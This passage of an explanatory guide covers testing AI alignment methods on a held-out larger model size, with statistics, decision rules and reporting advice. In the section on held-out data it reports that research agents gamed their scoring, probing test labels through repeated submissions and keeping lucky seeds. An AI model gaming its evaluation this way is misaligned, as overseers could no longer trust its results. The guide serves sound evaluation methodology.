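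The formula can describe a reversal, but data from before the bend contain very little information about it. With those values, a gradual bend ($f = 1$) raises the failure rate by about 6%, for example from 10% to 10.6%, in a model one tenth the size at which the bend occurs. A sharper bend ($f = 0.2$) raises it by about one part in a million. No realistic number of runs would detect the second change, and few alignment studies could detect the first. The formula also has six constants, but a five-size ladder provides only five average benefits.

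The curve $5 + 4x - 1.5x^2$ shows how much a wider range of model sizes helps. With three evenly spaced sizes, curvature can be measured as the first benefit plus the third, minus twice the second, which is zero for a straight line. For the models from 0.1B to 1B it is −0.75, but if each benefit has 2 points of noise, the standard error is 4.9. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the curvature would take about 170 times as many runs. With sizes of 0.1B, 10B and 1,000B, the curvature is −12, which would be detectable with the original number of runs. However, that range already includes a model on which the method does harm, the 1,000B one.

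*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* reports that its formula extrapolates quite accurately in machine learning more generally, but *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that such predictions remain inherently uncertain. A curve that is flat over the measured range may have reached its limit or may be about to improve sharply. A benefit that stays near zero on small models is ambiguous in the same way.

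Long extrapolations also depend heavily on the floor $a$. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, comparing two curves far beyond the data amounts to comparing their estimated floors, and those estimates are unreliable until the curves start to flatten. A method's predicted benefit in a very large model could therefore be the difference between two floor estimates that the small-model data barely constrain.

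Testing beyond a predicted crossover doesn't always show whether the prediction holds. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) studied the effect of enlarging a trained language model and training it further. Its fitted law predicted a crossover after enough further training. To look for it, the team doubled the size of 15M models and trained them on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter. By then, random variation was as large as the differences they wanted to measure, so they couldn't tell whether the law still held past the crossover. They saw no crossover when they enlarged a 0.5B model to 1B.

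## Testing on a larger held-out model and deciding what to do

A trend on small models may reverse on larger ones, so the most direct check is to test the method on a larger model. The result is convincing only if the researchers didn't use that model to develop the method. A size kept back this way is called a held-out size, and it is usually the largest they have the resources to test.

### Why the largest model should stay out of development

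Researchers rarely run a size ladder only once. If the benefit dips at 3B, for example, they change the training data and run every size again. After enough rounds, they have fitted the method to the quirks and lucky runs of the models on the ladder, so a consistent benefit across those models is weak evidence that the method will help any other model.

Tuning a method heavily on a benchmark can raise its benchmark score without improving much else. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit some of the methods that their AI agents had tuned on safety benchmarks. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the benchmark ranking scored 5.4, and the top method scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the top method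 2.1. The team audited only four methods for each type of failure, so it couldn't tell whether the gains had stopped or only slowed.

A held-out model size prevents this problem if researchers test on it only once. Suppose a method passes if its benefit at that size is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. A useless method then has a 5% chance of passing, no matter how many other methods the researchers tried on the smaller models. If they revise the method after each failure and test again, the chance of at least one false pass rises to 23% after five tests and 40% after ten.

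Burns and colleagues provide a good example of the procedure. They checked their weak-to-strong methods against correct labels many times during development, but held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks. On the language tasks, they tuned training settings using only smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets. Tuning on GPT-4 therefore can't explain why their confidence loss helped most when GPT-4 was the student. But GPT-4 belonged to the same model family as the smaller models, so they didn't test whether the result holds in a new family.

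Researchers have to retune the learning rate and similar settings at the held-out size, but they should not change the method itself, the judge or the rule for stopping training.

When AI agents do the research, telling them to leave the held-out data alone is not enough. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues removed the test labels from their agents' workspace but let the agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents worked out a question's correct label by changing their answer to it and checking whether the score rose. Others trained with many seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Chen and colleagues later never mentioned their held-out benchmark to their agents, and stored it under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read.

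### A method that gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4

In a study published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a 4B Qwen model on labels from a 0.5B one. They measured success by performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 1 when the 4B model does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

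The researchers acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set, because the agents could submit as often as they liked. New tasks give better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The researchers retuned its settings for these tasks but didn't change the method. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on coding.

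They then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of preference data. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat test, not the one that had scored 0.97. It works in four steps:

1. Before any training, ask the student which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders.
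2. Compare these preferences with the supervisor's labels to estimate when the supervisor is likely to be wrong.
3. Train the student on the corrected labels.
4. Repeat the estimate with the trained student's predictions, then correct the labels and train again.

On the production data, Sonnet 4's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences in the wrong way. They had the model choose A or B immediately and didn't try letting it reason first or scoring the full text of each answer.

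The benefit failed to transfer, but this doesn't show that it reverses with size. The model family, the data and the training system all changed along with size, and the way of asking for preferences may have been a poor fit. The measure also changed from PGR to points, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The second-best method failed on coding with the same two Qwen models used for mathematics, so a change of task can make a method fail even when model size stays the same. The method relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate on coding than on mathematics. Something similar may have happened on Sonnet 4, where the method also depended on the model's preferences before training.

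Testing the same method on 8B and 14B Qwen3 base models, with the original supervisor, data and scoring, would isolate the effect of size much better. If the benefit held there, the researchers could change the data next and the model family after that. Testing only small models could also lead researchers to discard methods that would work on larger ones. Wen and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, but might work on more capable ones.

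### Ten methods that kept working on larger models

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues is more encouraging. For each of ten alignment failures, the team took a method developed on one model and reran it on a larger one.

| Failure | Developed on | Tested on | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, sycophancy and reward hacking | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
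| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Deception | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty and social bias | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 |

All ten methods still beat the untrained model at the larger size, on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. If the methods had no effect on larger models and each result were a coin toss, all ten would beat the untrained model about once in a thousand times. The ten results aren't fully independent, since the study used only seven pairs of models, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. In Petri audits of the larger models, the trained versions were also at least as safe as the untrained ones.

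Chen and colleagues describe the gain as preserved, but they present it as bars on a chart rather than as figures, so it is less clear how much of the benefit remained. If the benefit was smaller on the larger model, size wouldn't necessarily be the cause. The team chose each method from the leading candidates by the small model's score on the unseen benchmark, so that score is probably a little too high. They didn't use the larger model's score to choose. Rerunning the chosen method on the small model with new seeds would allow a fairer comparison.

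The headline size ratio of 4.7 comes from a pair of models in different families, and three other tests also change family. Within one family, the largest ratio is 4.5. Six of the ten tests roughly doubled the model's size, and none used a model larger than 14B parameters. The study shows that the methods transfer across small increases in size, but it doesn't establish a trend because it tested only two sizes for each failure.

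The two Anthropic studies therefore don't conflict. The August tests used the same benchmarks and the same code for the method, with a modest increase in model size. The methods may also have been easier to transfer, because about three quarters of the ones the agents proposed built training data from the target model's own answers, so rerunning them on a larger model would produce new data suited to that model.

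Researchers should hold out tasks as well as a model size, because a method could pass at every size on one benchmark and still fail on others. In a separate experiment, agents tried to reduce prompt injection using just one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% of the gap on a benchmark they hadn't used and widened it by 11.9% on another.

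### The Claude Opus 4.8 trial was a new search

Chen and colleagues also report a trial on a much more capable model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score on a Petri audit of ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

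In this trial, Sonnet 5 ran a new search on the Opus checkpoint instead of carrying over a method from the small models. The result therefore shows that automated search can work on a large model, but not that small-model results predict what will work there. The 65% is also the best of many attempts on the audit that guided the search. The team's week-long runs on a 32B and a 72B model were new searches as well.

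The small-model experiments might even have discouraged someone from trying a data-only search on Opus. For sycophancy in the 2B Qwen model, agents that could choose the data but had to use ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when they could also change the training method. Sonnet 5 could change only the data, though the two tests were too different to compare directly.

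### Four possible decisions

Once the method is final, researchers should rerun it on the smaller models with new seeds, write down a prediction for the held-out size, and then test that size. The result leads to one of four decisions. Researchers set the pass condition before these runs, including the minimum benefit and the limits on decline and side effects.

| Decision | Evidence | Next step |
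|---|---|---|
| Reject | At some counted size, the whole 95% interval for the benefit is below the minimum, or a side effect clearly exceeds its limit | Drop the claim, or revise the method and find a new held-out size |
| Gather more data | The result is neither a clear pass nor a clear failure, or something important besides size changed | Run one more round, with its size fixed in advance |
| Accept within the tested range | The measured benefit reaches the minimum at every counted size, the held-out interval is above zero, and the decline and side effects are within their limits | Use the method on similar models within that range |
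| Accept provisionally for the next size up | The method also works in a second family, the whole forecast interval for the next size is above the minimum, and no side effect is on course to exceed its limit | Plan to use the method on the next model, but retest it before release |

Researchers shouldn't automatically reject a method because its result isn't statistically significant. If the interval runs from −1 to 6 points, the method may be useless or very useful, and more seeds could show which. Researchers should add the new seeds to the old ones instead of replacing them. They should also stop after the planned round, because adding seeds until the result passes would lead them to accept too many useless methods.

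Under these rules, the decision after the Sonnet 4 trial is to collect more data. The evidence doesn't justify using the method on Sonnet 4, but too many things changed to reject the method in general. The August methods have passed a useful transfer test, but they would need to be tested at more sizes before anyone could accept them across a range of sizes or forecast their benefit in a larger model.

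A narrow pass after a long search also calls for more data. In the 72B run, agents submitted 227 trained models, and the winner had to be no more likely than the original model to refuse harmless requests. It passed that check by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this result is noisy, and the same model could easily fail the check in a new audit.

### An example with five sizes

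Suppose a method is meant to reduce harmful answers. The researchers develop it on four models, from 0.5B to 16B parameters, and hold out a 50B model. They require the benefit to be at least 2 points at every size and to shrink by no more than 3 points per tenfold increase in size (allowing for uncertainty). Refusals of harmless requests may rise by no more than 3 points. All the numbers below are invented, and every run uses a new seed.

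| Model | Benefit with each seed, in points | Average benefit | Extra refusals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9, 6, 9 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 1.6B | 10, 7, 7 | 8 | 0.3 |
| 5B | 8, 10, 6 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 16B | 5, 8, 8 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 50B (held out) | 5, 3, 7 | 5 | 1.2 |

Earlier repeat runs showed that a single measurement of the benefit has a standard deviation of 2 points, so an average of three has a standard error of 1.15. Before testing the 50B model, the researchers fit a straight line to the average benefits at the other four model sizes. The line predicts a benefit of 7 points at 50B. Allowing for noise in both the line and the new measurement, the result should fall between 3.4 and 10.6.

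The measured benefit is 5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 7.3), which is lower than predicted but within the expected range. Across all five sizes, the benefit falls by 1.4 points per tenfold increase in size (interval from a fall of 2.8 to no change). The method meets every requirement, so the researchers can accept it for models from 0.5B to 50B parameters.

To decide about larger models, they extend the new line. If $x$ is the logarithm of model size, $k$ is the number of sizes and $\sigma$ is the standard error of each average, the standard error of the forecast is

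$$\text{SE}(x) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}.$$

| Next model | Forecast benefit | 95% interval | Extra refusals if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160B | 5.1 | 2.7 to 7.5 | about 1.9 |
| 500B | 4.4 | 1.4 to 7.4 | about 2.9 |

At 160B, the whole interval is above the 2-point minimum and the extra refusals stay within their limit. If a second family shows a similar pattern, the researchers can provisionally accept the method for that size. At 500B, the interval includes benefits below the minimum and the extra refusals are almost at their limit, so the researchers shouldn't extend the claim to that size. Both forecasts assume that the trend continues unchanged.

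If the average at 50B had been 2 points, the interval would have run from −0.3 to 4.3, and the researchers should have run more seeds. If the average had been −2, the interval would have run from −4.3 to 0.3, entirely below the minimum, and they should have rejected the method for that size. If they had then changed the method to fix the problem, the 50B model would have become part of development, and they would have needed a new held-out model.

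### When to test again

Acceptance applies to the models and conditions that the researchers tested. Burns and colleagues recommend checking past findings again as more becomes known about future models. Any of these changes should trigger a retest:

- a larger or more capable model than those in the accepted range, even one from the same family
- a new training recipe, including different pretraining data, post-training or architecture
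- more training after the method, since Anthropic notes that the August study didn't test whether the safety gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks
- a new ability that could defeat the method, such as recognising a safety test
- a baseline that has improved so much that few failures remain
- a newly discovered flaw in the test, such as leaked questions or a biased judge
- a new use, such as moving from short conversations to an agent that uses tools for hours

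A retest often needs only three seeds each for the method and the baseline on the new model, plus the side-effect tests, and doesn't have to repeat the whole ladder. In the example above, a retest at 160B should give a benefit between 1.8 and 8.4 points if the linear trend still holds. A result outside that range, even a better one, is a reason to investigate before relying on the trend again.

### What a report should disclose

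Readers need the size of the search and the rules of the test as well as the final curve. A report should include:

- the number of methods and settings tried, and which model sizes and tasks influenced the choices
- the pass condition, the prediction for the held-out size and proof that both came before the result
- how often anyone saw results from the held-out size, and what they tuned there
- every seed's result for the method and the baseline, including failed runs
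- anything besides size that changed at the held-out model
- whether a result on a larger model comes from rerunning the same method or from a new search
- the smallest side effect that the tests could reliably detect
- the decision, the range of models it covers and the changes that would trigger a retest

Readers who don't know a test's detection limit can mistake its failure to detect harm for evidence that a method is harmless. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability, but each of their ability tests had only 200 to 300 questions and could miss a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but every method passed. The team therefore says the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability was unchanged.
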